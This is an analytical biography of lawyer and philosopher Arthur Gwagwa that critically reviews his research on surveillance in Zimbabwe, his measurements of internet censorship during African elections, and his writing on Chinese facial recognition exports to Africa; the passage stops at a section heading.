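# Arthur Gwagwa: From Zimbabwean Human Rights Law to AI Ethics at Utrecht

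## Legal training, human rights work and the course of his career

Arthur Gwagwa, in full Ernest Arthur Gwagwa, is a lawyer and philosopher who works on the politics of the internet and artificial intelligence in Africa. He qualified as a lawyer in Zimbabwe and in England and Wales, though his public profiles don't list the dates. From 2013 or earlier until 2015, he wrote for the Zimbabwe Human Rights NGO Forum, a coalition of human rights groups, first on political violence and then on state surveillance. By 2016 he was at Strathmore University in Nairobi, studying internet censorship around African elections, and he still held a fellowship there in October 2017. He then earned a doctorate in philosophy at Utrecht University in the Netherlands. His dissertation on African unity and digital domination, *Re-imagining African Unity in a Digitally Interdependent World*, is dated 20 December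 2024.

Strathmore's Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology Law (CIPIT) studies how those two fields affect African law, policy and human rights, according to *Strathmore University* (2022), a grant record from the Hewlett Foundation, one of the centre's American funders. Gwagwa's fellowship was paid for by the Open Technology Fund (OTF), which spends US government money on research into online censorship and ways around it. Researchers choose a host institution and work from there, under the terms in the fund's *Information Controls Research Program*. Gwagwa wrote his doctorate within Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies (ESDiT), a ten-year Dutch research programme.

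The fellowship was about information controls, which are the technical, legal and social means that states or companies use to restrict, shape or watch what people say and read online. Modern Diplomacy's *An uneven balance* (2017) summarises a study of Zimbabwe, Zambia and Swaziland, three of the countries in his fellowship plan. It uses the term for four kinds of act with a political purpose: denying information (by filtering a website), disrupting it (by shutting down a network), monitoring it, and securing it, for example with encryption. Laws count too, as do informal requests from officials to phone companies. A researcher who only tests which websites load would therefore miss the controls in a country that blocks no sites but imprisons people for what they post. Calling something an information control does not show that it is wrong, since encryption protects dissidents as readily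 as ministries. The scholarly entry *Information controls* therefore considers how far a given control respects or restricts people's rights to information.

### Two admissions to practise

Most public information about Gwagwa's legal career comes from a short biography that CIPESA, a Ugandan research and advocacy group on internet policy, published online in 2016. The biography, *Arthur Gwagwa*, describes him as an advocate of the Supreme Court of Zimbabwe and a solicitor in England and Wales.

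Zimbabwe merged its advocates and attorneys into one profession in 1981, so lawyers there register as "legal practitioners" and may both advise clients and argue cases in any court, including the Supreme Court. "Advocate" is still the customary word for lawyers who specialise in courtroom work. In England and Wales, solicitors and barristers remain separate. A solicitor with a current practising certificate may advise clients, run their litigation and appear for them in the lower courts and in tribunals, but needs a further qualification to argue in the higher courts. Asylum appeals start in a tribunal, so a solicitor can take a refugee's case from the first interview to the first hearing without a barrister.

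That last point may matter, because CIPESA also credits him with a strong background in human rights and refugee law. It names no firm, law school, client or case. Organisations commonly ask fellows and speakers to supply their own biographies, and he probably supplied this one, in which case he is the source for both admissions and the refugee work. There is no particular reason to doubt them, but an entry in either country's register of practitioners would be better evidence.

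According to the same biography, he had spent the previous four years, so from about 2012, trying to shape state law and practice on internet governance, cybersecurity, privacy and surveillance. Again, it names no employer. Dated documents confirm his post at the Zimbabwe Human Rights NGO Forum from May 2013 to spring 2015. He addressed a symposium in Berlin on the Forum's behalf on 30 May 2013, and signed the acknowledgements of its surveillance report, from a 2013–14 project, as "Research Coordinator". He published an article under the same project in mid-2014 and wrote the Forum's quarterly political analysis in spring 2015. Everything before May 2013 is undocumented, including his degrees and the dates of both admissions, as is the period from spring 2015 to mid-2016.

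The Zimbabwe Human Rights NGO Forum dates from the food riots of 1998 and brings together twenty-one organisations concerned with organised violence and torture, mostly by state agents, according to its page *About the organisation*. It litigates as well as documents, and has over 700 active cases before the High Court, according to the same page. Gwagwa may have belonged to its International Liaison Office, but this is a guess based on the contact email address under his 2014 article, which begins with "intlo".

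### How surveillance became a rights question in Zimbabwe

The Interception of Communications Act dates from 2007. Its drafters had post and telephones in mind but added "any other related service or system", which let the state apply it to email and social networks without going back to parliament. A minister, not a judge, issues the warrants. Section 9 obliges internet providers to install equipment that makes interception possible. As mobile phones spread, the law came to affect most of the country. In his 2014 article *Baba Jukwa saga* in The Zimbabwean, Gwagwa put mobile use at 6.8% in 2006 and 72.1% in 2011.

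Zimbabwe adopted a new constitution on 22 May 2013. The previous constitution had protected people against arbitrary searches and had covered private correspondence. Section 57 of the new one created a separate right to privacy that expressly covered private communications, so opponents of the 2007 act could now object to it on constitutional grounds.

Within five months the government moved the other way. In October 2013 it issued regulations that required telecommunications companies to register their subscribers and created a central database of mobile users. According to *Freedom on the Net 2014* (2014), a survey of internet freedom by the American organisation Freedom House, the authorities could consult the data without a court order. They needed only a written request from a police officer of the rank of assistant commissioner, or an equivalent officer elsewhere. Statutory Instrument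 95 replaced these regulations in 2014, and Gwagwa welcomed it for barring the release of data without a warrant. However, the clause he quotes in support does not mention a warrant. It forbids release that would breach the constitution or threaten national security, which by his own account the repealed rules had also forbidden. The improvement depends entirely on the warrant requirement, which must appear elsewhere in the section.

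Meanwhile, police were arresting people for online posts. Freedom House's 2014 survey recorded the arrests of two ordinary Facebook users, one for alleging that President Robert Mugabe had died and one for posting a picture of a ballot marked for the opposition candidate. In February 2016 a constitutional ruling struck down the offence of criminal defamation, though "criminal insult" remained an offence. On 6 July 2016, during a mass stay-away against the government, WhatsApp stopped working for several hours. The government denied blocking it, but people in the telecoms sector told Freedom House that they had been instructed to block it. On the same day the regulator, POTRAZ, used the 2013 subscriber register, ostensibly an administrative measure, to threaten the protest's supporters on social media. It warned them that every SIM card in the country was registered to a named person and that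 "perpetrators can easily be identified".

### His writing as an advocate

Zambia voted on 11 August 2016, five weeks after the WhatsApp outage. Before the vote, Gwagwa published an article with CIPESA on social media and information controls in the campaign. He may have written it as part of the Nairobi fellowship, but CIPESA does not give the fellowship's starting date. He traces online politics in Zambia to 2011 to 2013, when President Michael Sata began using social media in his public diplomacy. By 2016 the government, the electoral commission, the opposition and civic groups were all using it.

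The article's central distinction is between vertical and horizontal flows of information. Vertical flows run from society up to the state, as officials collect what citizens say. The methods range from "responsiveness", where an official answers people on social media and learns what bothers them, to plain media monitoring. Horizontal flows, in the usual sense of the term, run among citizens. Gwagwa claims that the Zambian government had recently increased its online presence to encourage horizontal flows.

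This is a slightly odd fit, since a ministry posting on Facebook isn't one citizen talking to another. The most likely reading is that officials had joined the public conversation to influence it from inside. On that reading, the distinction is useful because it separates governments that want to know what people think from those that want to change what people think, neither of which has to block websites. It also shows how close consultation is to surveillance, since both are vertical flows and the same official can do both from the same account. The article is weaker as evidence about the 2016 election, because Gwagwa wrote it before the vote. In it he interpreted past events and sketched likely scenarios under President Edgar Lungu, a lawyer who had once defended press freedom and was now trying to stay in office.

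In his 2013 Berlin address, *Briefing paper by the Zimbabwe Human Rights NGO Forum*, Gwagwa argued that violence recurred in Zimbabwe because no one was ever held accountable for it. He gave estimates of some 50,000 dead in the war of the 1970s, 20,000 in the conflict in the south-west in the 1980s, and about 1,000 killed directly in the political strife after 2000. After each period of violence, he said, the country had described impunity as amnesty, reconciliation or national unity. He wanted investigations into every death in the 2008 election violence, a truth and justice commission, and enforcement of the new constitutional ban on soldiers and police being active in political parties.

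He also wanted Zimbabwe to ratify the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, and he set out the opposing case at some length. David Coltart, then a senator and a minister in the unity government, argued that pressing for ratification during the negotiations would have wrecked them, because the men who had to agree to a transition were the ones who feared prosecution. Gwagwa did not really rebut this. He turned to what might make ratification easier later: a common position among southern African states, more African judges at the court, and ratification by the United States, Russia and China.

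Two passages in the address bear on his later philosophy. In the first, he asked that education reflect "the collective ethos (Ubuntu)" of traditional institutions, and he also warned against using cultural relativism to deny universal rights. Ubuntu is the southern African idea that a person is a person through other persons. In the second, he criticised a Russian law on the monitoring of NGOs because international human rights law does not accept the protection of sovereignty as a reason to restrict freedom of association. He first encountered sovereignty as a government's justification for restrictions, a decade before he argued for African sovereignty in the digital sphere.

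Gwagwa turned to surveillance through a project run jointly with Privacy International, a London charity, and Canada's International Development Research Centre. The project's first-year report, the Zimbabwe Human Rights Forum's *Communications & Political Intelligence Surveillance on Human Rights Defenders in Zimbabwe*, combines a review of law and literature with interviews and focus groups from the summer of 2013. Gwagwa and his team concluded that the constitution's guarantees failed in practice because statutes contradicted them and no court supervised the agencies. They found that surveillance and censorship rose at times of high political activity, such as around the election of 31 July 2013, and that journalists and human rights defenders were the usual targets. They compared Zimbabwe with South Africa, whose constitution they admired for spelling out privacy in detail, but they noted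 that South Africa's interception law tended to put the state's interests first.

The report's legal analysis holds up well, but its empirical evidence is thinner. It lists only seven informants, one of them an internet access provider. The interviews were also meant to train the informants in privacy issues, which is reasonable in a campaign but awkward in a study. The team expected to find significant evidence of invasions of privacy in the literature and did, but that literature consisted largely of reports by other human rights groups and foreign governments.

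The report cites investigative journalism as having "revealed" that Zimbabwe enlisted Chinese and Iranian agencies to strengthen its cyber-surveillance. In his 2014 Zimbabwean article, however, Gwagwa called the reports of Chinese assistance unconfirmed, which is probably accurate.

That article concerned Baba Jukwa, an anonymous Facebook page that appeared in January 2013 and accused the ruling party, ZANU-PF, of corruption and violence, apparently from within. In mid-2014 police arrested Edmund Kudzayi, editor of the Sunday Mail, in connection with the page. Gwagwa quoted statements attributed to Kudzayi about taking control of an email account and passing internet addresses to a contact in the Ministry of Defence. He mainly asked whose security the state was defending. Because the ruling party had captured the organs of the state, he wrote, nobody could tell whether the prosecutions protected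 the nation, the government or the party. He granted for the sake of argument that the cyber threats were real and applied the standard human rights test: surveillance must have a basis in law, be necessary for a legitimate aim and be proportionate to it. He therefore demanded that a judge authorise every interception, and that a civilian-led computer emergency response team, which handles hacking and similar incidents, take over the work from the military, the police and the President's Office.

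He would have housed that team within POTRAZ, the telecoms regulator. The suggestion was reasonable in 2014 but looks worse in hindsight, because a former director in the intelligence services became head of POTRAZ in October 2016. The article is also inconsistent about what the state could do. Gwagwa takes the hiring of an outsider to unmask the page as a sign that the government struggled with anonymity and encryption, but a paragraph later he takes the unmasking as confirmation that its technical capabilities had grown. The methods in the quoted statements are a changed password and a persuasive request to Google, which support the first conclusion much better than the second.

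By 2015 he was also criticising his own side. In 263Chat's *Zimbabwe Political Analysis Quarter 1 2015* (2015), written with the help of Dorothy Mudavanhu, he argued that analysts had watched the state close democratic space but neglected how the opposition closed its own. The Movement for Democratic Change (MDC) had just got a breakaway group of its MPs expelled from parliament and then declined to contest the by-elections, in effect handing the seats to ZANU-PF. He added that civic groups had earlier ceded their independence to the MDC. The essay draws on political scientists and Zimbabwean commentators and contains no original research.

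It does introduce his lasting concern with China's influence in Africa. He wrote that China dealt with Zimbabwe without reference to international norms, and that its illiberal influence there and in the wider region was worrying. According to CIPESA's biography of him the following year, one aim of the Nairobi project was to examine how norms and technology spread from China, Russia and Iran to the African countries under study. Until then, he had little evidence beyond press reports.

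## Measuring internet censorship during African elections

The Nairobi fellowship let Gwagwa collect his own evidence. In 2016 CIPESA named five countries he planned to document and compare: Djibouti, Kenya, Zimbabwe, Zambia and Swaziland (now Eswatini). His undated profile for RightsCon, a digital rights conference, appears to describe the different plan of a later project, which the Open Technology Fund calls "Sub Saharan-Africa Cyber Regionalism and Elections". The profile lists Ethiopia, Rwanda, Nigeria, Kenya, Cameroon, Zimbabwe and South Sudan, and covers phishing and similar attacks as well as blocked websites.

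The published reports match neither list very well. The fellowship produced studies of Zimbabwe, Zambia and Swaziland, and Gwagwa also worked on The Gambia, which was not in the plan. The later project produced studies of Rwanda, Lesotho and Angola, and only Rwanda had been on its list. When the Angolan report came out in November 2017, Gwagwa was a senior research fellow at CIPIT. Kenya was on both lists, but the Ford Foundation, not the OTF, funded CIPIT's main Kenyan study, *The Nature of Information Controls* (2019). Such changes are normal in fieldwork that depends on elections, visas and safe places to leave equipment, but they mean the countries are not a sample from which to generalise about Africa.

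### How the tests work

The studies combine software tests with interviews and legal analysis, an approach Gwagwa credits to the Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto. The software comes from the Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a free software project that has developed tests for blocked websites and apps since 2011.

Internet providers block sites on their own networks, so someone has to run the test from inside one. In Zambia, the probe was a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, connected to the mobile operator MTN. It tested the web addresses on a global list and on a local list that the researchers had compiled. For each address, it followed the steps a browser takes to load a page and recorded any that failed.

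The probe first looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). A provider can block the site at this step by returning a false address. The probe then tries to connect to the address using TCP/IP, the basic rules for connecting machines on the internet, and a censor can drop or reset that connection. If the connection opens, the probe requests the page over HTTP, the protocol of the web. A censor can then cut the exchange or substitute a different page.

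A control server on an uncensored network makes the same requests, and the software compares the results. It flags possible DNS interference if the addresses differ, and possible TCP/IP interference if a connection fails only on the local network. It flags possible HTTP interference if a request fails, returns a different status code, or returns a page whose length, headers and title all differ from the control's.

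OONI calls such a mismatch an anomaly, and many anomalies have causes other than censorship. Large websites direct visitors to the nearest server, so the addresses often differ between countries. Some sites show different pages in different places, and some break. OONI therefore treats a block as confirmed only when the user receives a block page it recognises, a notice that the provider serves in place of the site.

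Two further tests look for middleboxes, which are devices inside a network that can inspect or alter traffic. One sends a deliberately malformed request to a server that returns whatever it receives. If the request comes back changed, or an error message comes back instead, a device along the way has read it. The other sends headers with odd capitalisation and checks whether anything has changed the capitalisation. Both tests could miss sophisticated equipment. A positive result also does not prove censorship, because many providers use middleboxes to store copies of popular pages and save bandwidth.

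Interviews and legal analysis cover controls that a probe can't detect, such as a police summons or a phone call to an editor. Gwagwa sorted controls into three "generations", a scheme he borrowed from the Canadian researchers Ronald Deibert and Rafal Rohozinski. The first is blocking and filtering, the second is laws and pressures that lead people to censor themselves, and the third is surveillance and campaigns to drown out or discredit opponents. According to Modern Diplomacy, his tests in Zimbabwe found no strong evidence of censorship, but the state monitored WhatsApp and Facebook for criticism of the president, police and army. The Zimbabwean report used the three generations, but the Zambian and Swazi reports each took their criteria from a different framework, which makes the promised comparison between countries harder.

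The interviews are also biased toward activists and journalists, who are easier to reach but know more about the effects of censorship than about who ordered it. CIPIT's later team found it hard to get most of the relevant legal and technical officers to talk, possibly because the officers feared going on record.

### Ten failures in Zambia

Gwagwa co-wrote the Zambian study, *Zambia* (2016), with Xynou, Filastò and two others. Their probe tested 1,303 websites on MTN's network from polling day, 11 August 2016, until 24 August. Ninety came from a list made for Zambia, mostly of sites with political criticism or human rights material. Ten of the 1,303 failed consistently, and none returned a block page. The opposition's websites loaded normally, as did the Zambian Watchdog, a news site that had been inaccessible for months in 2013 and 2014.

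With no block page to confirm censorship, the study checked how often each of the ten sites had failed from OONI's control servers that July and August, because a site that fails everywhere is weak evidence of blocking in Zambia. One proxy service failed 65.3% of the time, so its failure in Zambia is almost no evidence of blocking. The best candidates for blocking are the four sites that failed in fewer than 1% of control tests: a drugs forum, the World Zionist Organization, the dating site pof.com and cidh.org, which belongs to the Organization of American States. Pinterest and the World Economic Forum failed about 7% of the time, and the study concedes that MTN may not have blocked either. The study's summary wrongly puts the Forum's rate below 1%, and Modern Diplomacy repeated the error.

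Chance cannot plausibly explain most of these failures. The study records eleven or twelve for each site. If failures were independent, a site that fails 7% of the time would fail twelve times in a row less than once in a trillion attempts. Something was consistently stopping the connections, but it may not have been a censor. Websites sometimes refuse visitors from a whole country or network, often to keep out spam and attacks, and from inside MTN's network this can look the same as a block by the provider. The study raises this possibility for the World Zionist Organization's site, and it seems just as plausible for the other three, which also failed at the connection stage in the same way. A government in a tight election would also seem to have little reason to block a drugs forum while leaving its fiercest domestic critics online.

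In the study, OONI states that none of the ten cases can be confirmed. But it also states that they "indicate the presence of censorship equipment", although both middlebox tests found nothing.

Testing a single network can show only what one provider did to the listed sites on the test days. A block page on MTN would have proved censorship by a major operator, though not a national order. MTN's mostly clean result proves less, because Zambia had three mobile operators and sixteen internet providers, and the state-owned Zamtel had the most internet subscriptions. A test on Zamtel would also have helped to interpret the ten failures. If a site failed only on MTN, the likely cause would be MTN's own policy or a fault, while failure on every network would mean either a national order or the website blocking visitors from Zambia.

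A later case in Zimbabwe showed how much the choice of which network to test matters. According to APC (2018), an international network of internet rights groups, OONI's data from 2016 onwards had shown no censorship there until a tweet in 2018 drew attention to zimelection.com, a voter information site. Tests across several providers then found that one, a state-owned company, was blocking the site.

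Zambia's next election produced much better evidence. On 12 August 2021, WhatsApp, Twitter and Facebook stopped working, and OONI's *Zambia* (2021) concludes that providers had blocked them. Again there was no block page, but connections failed in the same way on at least seven networks that day, as the device and server were setting up encryption. The services had worked the day before and worked again by 14 August. Users and a Facebook spokesperson independently reported the disruption. A website's own refusal or a fault at one operator could not plausibly explain all of this. Volunteers had by then contributed more than 742,000 measurements from 20 Zambian networks, which gave OONI a baseline for comparison.

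### The Gambia, Lesotho and Rwanda

The Gambian study was meant to be another test of websites, around the presidential election of 1 December 2016. Filastò, Gwagwa and Xynou report in *The Gambia* (2016) that the probe stopped working a few hours after the team connected it. This proved very little, since a power cut would have had the same effect, so they turned to data from outside the country.

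Internet providers constantly tell one another which blocks of addresses they can reach, and RIPE, a European internet registry, archives those announcements from collectors around the world. Just after 20:04 UTC on 30 November, the eve of the vote, Gambian routes began to disappear. All 18 collectors in the study recorded a withdrawal within about 80 seconds. Google's traffic figures for Gambia fit the same pattern. Some routes returned for 20 minutes early on 2 December, and service resumed from 11:28 that morning, after voting had finished.

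This is strong evidence of a national shutdown, and the timing points to the government. The authors also infer from the quick recovery that the providers had coordinated closely with the government. In their data, six of seven networks returned at least partly within five minutes, but one switch at a shared international gateway could also have produced that without any coordination between providers.

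In Lesotho, by contrast, which voted on 3 June 2017, the tests found nothing and the main result came from interviews. Gwagwa ran OONI probes before and during the election and spoke to people in government, politics and civil society in Maseru. His report, *When governments defriend social media* (2017), describes two failed attempts to shut off certain websites, according to the Open Technology Fund's summary (2017). The government couldn't censor Facebook or Twitter without help from internet providers and the communications regulator, and the regulator pushed back. Interviews were the right tool because no network test can detect a block that never happened. But the finding therefore depends on people's accounts, and the regulator would have had good reason to encourage this one.

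In his study of Rwanda's presidential election on 4 August 2017, Gwagwa tested ten websites and found that five were blocked, including the independent outlets Inyenyeri News, The Rwandan and Le Prophete. He also interviewed journalists and civil society figures in Kigali, and reported that the government had pressed companies to take down content and had monitored WhatsApp conversations.

Gwagwa picked sites that the government was likely to target, so the five in ten that were blocked can't be read as a national blocking rate. The figure depends as much on how well he guessed as on how much Rwanda censored. If he had added the roughly 1,200 general sites from the Zambian test and all of them had opened, the share would have dropped from 50% to about 0.4%, with no change in what Rwandans could read. For the same reason, comparing Rwanda's 50% with Zambia's 0.8% doesn't show that Rwanda censored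 65 times as much. The useful finding is which sites were blocked, since half a dozen critical outlets may be most of the independent news in a small country.

The blocks were probably not election measures either. Freedom House's *Rwanda* describes the three named outlets as blocked for years, while YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and WhatsApp stayed available. This evidence is not fully independent, because Freedom House cites Gwagwa's report for those sites.

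### Control without blocking in Angola

Angola held its general election on 23 August 2017. For *Digital Media* (2017), Gwagwa spent four days in Luanda interviewing journalists and activists. He also used OONI data, probably from two vantage points. The report's summary lists two, while the main text lists four but identifies only two networks. The two passages also give different dates.

The malformed-request test detected signs of traffic manipulation throughout, so middleboxes were probably present. Gwagwa found no block page, and news and human rights sites appeared to be accessible. A few sites failed on particular days with different errors, which is weaker evidence than the steady failures in Zambia. He wrote that the failures could be false positives and that the middleboxes might be inactive or serve some other purpose.

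The fieldwork added little evidence about foreign involvement, which had long worried Gwagwa. One interviewee said that China and Israel supported Angola's signals intelligence, and another described a phone call that a Chinese voice kept interrupting. The middlebox tests did not identify a manufacturer. In Zambia, the Citizen Lab had detected a device made by Blue Coat, a Californian company, in 2013, though press reports blamed Huawei and ZTE for the country's filtering equipment.

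Gwagwa's main conclusion was that Angola could restrict speech online without blocking anything. Few people could afford to be online. His report puts internet use at about 17% in one passage and 26% in another, and describes parts of the Cabinda enclave as having no electricity for two or three days a week. The two mobile operators belonged largely to people in or close to the government. Unitel's owners included the state oil company and Isabel dos Santos, the president's daughter, and most of Movicel's shareholders were senior officials. A package of five media acts, which parliament began considering in 2016, also made it a crime to publish text or images "offensive to individuals" and created a media regulator. The government and the largest party would together appoint six of the regulator's eleven members.

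The legal argument is the strongest. A journalist who risks prison for a post may well not write it, and Angola had already convicted several journalists of defamation. Ownership gave the state the means to interfere, but it doesn't prove that the state did. The argument about cost is the most doubtful, because high prices limit who can speak but aren't censorship on that basis alone. Gwagwa treats poverty and expensive data partly as a policy of keeping opponents offline, but he offers little evidence of intent, and he mentions a new internet exchange that was supposed to improve service. His interviewee Elias Isaac, of the Open Society Initiative for Southern Africa, gave a simpler explanation, which was that so few Angolans used the internet that the government had no pressing reason to interfere with it.

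His witnesses also disagreed about whether repression was easing. Mariana Abreu of Amnesty International thought it had eased since 2016. She said nobody had been prosecuted over their use of Facebook, although people censored themselves there. Elsewhere, the report mentions prosecutions and detentions over critical posts.

Gwagwa predicted that Angola would keep the poor majority offline and use the new laws to encourage self-censorship, while making superficial reforms. Later events give this only loose support. Angola had a National Security Bill by February 2024, and in December 2025 the commentator Rui Verde published an article on "unconstitutionalities" in its security and vandalism laws. Both appear in a publication list from the University of Glasgow's surveillance oversight project, *Watching the watchers*. Gwagwa expected more security legislation, but its existence does not show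 that Angolans now say less online, and it is irrelevant to his claim about cost. The prediction is also hard to refute because it has no date or measure. A fair test would need prosecution figures, data prices and network measurements from the 2022 election onwards.

### Election shutdowns since then

Gwagwa thought that laws, surveillance and propaganda were becoming more important across the region. Some of his Zambian interviewees believed that their government had realised mass blocking was futile, but the 2021 election showed otherwise. In Zimbabwe, CIPIT found no shutdown during the 2018 campaign and suggested that governments hesitate to disrupt the internet because their economies depend on it. But the same study records that Zimbabwe cut off all internet services in January 2019, after protests over fuel prices.

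Shutdowns have become more common since 2016, when there were 75 worldwide, according to Access Now figures cited by CIPIT. *Resilience and resistance* (2026), by Access Now, a campaign group, counts at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, the most it has recorded, though better monitoring may account for some of the increase. Thirty of them were in 15 African countries. The comparable African figure for 2024 was 21, according to ISS Africa, a security research institute. ADF Magazine's *Internet Shutdowns Spread in Africa* (2026) gives a higher African total of 36 for 2025, which it attributes to the same group's research. It also reports that Tanzania cut access for five days around its October 2025 election while government forces cracked down on protesters. Armed conflict, not elections, was the leading cause of shutdowns worldwide for the third year running.

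Zambia voted again on 13 August 2026. In June the government promised not to restrict the internet deliberately and said it had been unable to establish the cause of the 2021 disruption, according to allAfrica's *CPJ Joins Call for Zambian Authorities to Keep Internet On During Elections* (2026). Zambia has since changed two of the laws that concerned Gwagwa in 2016, passing an access to information act and repealing the offence of defaming the president. MISA Regional (2026), a southern African press freedom group, called both changes historic, but also "paper victories" that official silence had neutralised.

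## From internet controls to AI policy

Gwagwa's 2017 study of Angola had little on China beyond what two interviewees told him. In March 2018 Zimbabwe signed a publicly announced agreement with CloudWalk Technology, a Chinese company that makes facial recognition software, and Gwagwa, by then a senior fellow at Strathmore, began to write about artificial intelligence. The new subject was fairly close to his earlier one, since he had already counted surveillance among the information controls, and a camera that recognises faces extends surveillance to people who never go online. His evidence changed more. Outsiders can't test a police camera system the way they can use a probe to test whether a website loads, so he now worked mainly from press reports, official statements and other people's research.

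### The case against Chinese exports

He made the case with Lisa Garbe, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The article is undated but probably comes from late 2018, because it describes the CloudWalk deal as recent and mentions Google employees' opposition to a search engine for China, which became public that August.

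In *Exporting Repression?*, Gwagwa and Garbe describe the agreement as an exchange in which CloudWalk would get images of African faces to train its software and the government would get a new way to watch its population. Facial recognition software makes more mistakes on kinds of faces that are rare in its training data, so a company with mostly Chinese data has a commercial reason to want African data. Gwagwa and Garbe conclude that Beijing uses developing countries as laboratories for its surveillance technology. They mention similar deals in Angola and Ethiopia but give no details.

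Gwagwa and Garbe also thought Western suppliers were easier to hold to account. A French company, OT-Morpho, ran the system that managed the results of Kenya's 2017 presidential election. After hackers allegedly broke into the election data to rig the count, the opposition leader, Raila Odinga, complained to the French government, and the company agreed to an outside audit. Western firms also face pressure from their own staff, as Google did. Gwagwa and Garbe expected it to be harder to get CloudWalk to explain how it stored and used Zimbabweans' facial data. They wanted African legislators and civil society to press for safeguards, and the groups that already monitor telecom operators such as Vodafone to monitor Chinese software companies too.

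One election is weak evidence for a general claim about Western firms. OT-Morpho agreed to an audit only after Kenya's most prominent opposition politician intervened, and the article does not report what the auditors found. The Google protest concerned a product for China, so it is little evidence of whether employees would object to a sale to Zimbabwe. It is more plausible that a complainant has more ways to pressure a company in Paris than a company in Guangzhou.

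Gwagwa and Garbe had good grounds for saying that the agreement existed and that legal protection was weak, since fewer than a fifth of African countries had signed the African Union's convention on cybersecurity and personal data. They offered no evidence that CloudWalk had trained its software on Zimbabwean faces or that Zimbabwean police had used it on anyone. They inferred both from the terms of the deal and from China's conduct in Xinjiang, where the authorities compel people to give biometric data and use AI to track them.

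They name no Chinese supplier in any of their African examples, and the danger in each came from a government's choices or from poor security. A British company, De La Rue, supplied Rwanda's identity card, whose central database worried them. Tunisia dropped a plan to encrypt the data on its identity cards, which would have kept the authorities as well as fraudsters from reading it. In Kenya the supplier was French.

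### What became of the CloudWalk agreement

Zimbabwean officials attended the signing at CloudWalk's headquarters in Guangzhou on 26 March 2018, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Academy of Science CloudWalk to Export AI Technology to Zimbabwe*. *Zimbabwe govt selects CloudWalk for mass facial recognition project*, from the trade news site Biometric Update, called the deal a "strategic cooperation framework agreement". It was to cover a financial service network, security at airports and at railway and bus stations, and a national database of faces. Framework agreements usually set out intentions and leave purchases to later contracts, so the signing doesn't show that any of this was built. MISA Zimbabwe's *Digest* (2018) described the details of the country's new agreements with China as "sketchy" and relied on the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, for its information about the CloudWalk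 agreement.

Accounts differ on who proposed the deal. Biometric Update's *Implementation of CloudWalk facial recognition technology in Zimbabwe progressing in stages* reports that a CloudWalk manager told the Global Times that Zimbabwe had arrived with its own comprehensive plan for infrastructure, technology and biology. Four years later, the same site reported that CloudWalk had suggested the partnership. The manager had an interest in saying that Zimbabwe proposed it, but Zimbabwean officials were clearly keen. Global Voices' *How Zimbabwe's biometric ID scheme (and China’s AI aspirations) threw a wrench* (2020) quotes Christopher Mutsvangwa, an adviser to President Emmerson Mnangagwa, looking forward to people buying groceries by scanning their faces. Mutsvangwa also signed for a separate donation of facial recognition software for borders and airports from Hikvision, another Chinese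 company, according to Biometric Update's *Zimbabwe to use Hikvision facial recognition technology for border control*.

The CloudWalk project was still unfinished in June 2022. The Biometric Update headline *CloudWalk has Zimbabwean’s face biometrics, but trust in voter roll still lacking* implies that the company had the data, but the article opens by saying that CloudWalk was getting nearer to a database of all registered voters "step by slow step". Global Voices also described an agreement "being implemented in stages", and Biometric Update may have drawn on that account. It remains unclear how many faces CloudWalk received, if any, and whether the project produced a working system.

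Policy writers were less cautious. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Feldstein, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, listed CloudWalk's "mass surveillance facial recognition project" in Zimbabwe alongside Huawei's camera networks in Kenya, Zambia and Uganda. He asked whether such exports drive repression or only reinforce it. The CloudWalk deal isn't evidence for either answer until someone shows what Zimbabwe installed.

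### African demand for surveillance

In *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023), Bulelani Jili, a Harvard researcher on Africa-China relations, looks at the same trade from the buyers' side. Jili argues that African governments seek out these systems for their own reasons. Kenya fears terrorism, after attacks such as the one in 2013 that killed 67 people at a Nairobi shopping centre. Uganda and South Africa mainly cite crime. Chinese companies offer a complete package, and soft loans from a Chinese state bank make it affordable.

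Nairobi is Jili's best evidence. Kenya awarded its first contract for surveillance cameras to a Chinese company in 2012, for about $3.8 million, and the system came into service ten months late. Kenya's auditor-general found that staff sent to China to learn to operate it had spent the visit inspecting parts. The control room's manual was in Chinese, and most of the cameras in the city centre stopped working within months. The government then brought in Huawei, which connected 1,800 cameras to a command centre serving 195 police stations. Chinese pressure alone can't easily explain why Kenya would buy a much larger system after these failures, though cheap credit might help explain it. Jili (2025) suggests in *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa* that officials treat each failure as a reason to buy more technology.

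Jili also reports that crime rose in the parts of Kenya that had the cameras. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because police presumably put cameras where they expect crime.

Jili disagrees with Gwagwa and Garbe mostly about China's motive. They believed Beijing was testing its tools on developing countries. Jili found no evidence from Kenya, Uganda or South Africa that the Chinese state had worked with Hikvision to steal data. Jili says similar allegations against Huawei remain unproven, but still regards hidden access as a real risk. Gwagwa and Garbe therefore wanted closer scrutiny of the seller, whereas Jili wants the United States and its allies to help with the problems that lead governments to buy, and to offer safer products at affordable prices.

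Gwagwa and Garbe worried most about sales to non-democratic governments, while Jili cites research showing that a country's type of government is a poor predictor of whether it buys the technology. Both views could be right, since a democracy and a dictatorship can buy the same cameras and use them very differently.

Gwagwa, Garbe and Jili all think that governments are installing these systems before they have laws to restrain them. Jili rejects Huawei's defence that it only supplies the equipment and the police are responsible for its use, which is close to Gwagwa and Garbe's demand for corporate accountability. Jili also warns against romanticising African choice when loans and a lack of alternatives narrow it. Gagliardone (2020), in *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, takes a similar middle position, arguing that some of the fears follow from actual abuses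 of Chinese-supplied systems and others from untested assumptions.

The CloudWalk deal seems to need both explanations. Demand explains the officials' enthusiasm, but not why a company would accept access to voters' faces in return for its equipment. In later work, Jili adds a risk that neither side advertised. A state that buys surveillance to strengthen itself may lose some sovereignty, because it hands part of its policing to a foreign company. Gwagwa raised a related concern in a 2023 essay on digital sovereignty.

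### A survey of AI in Africa

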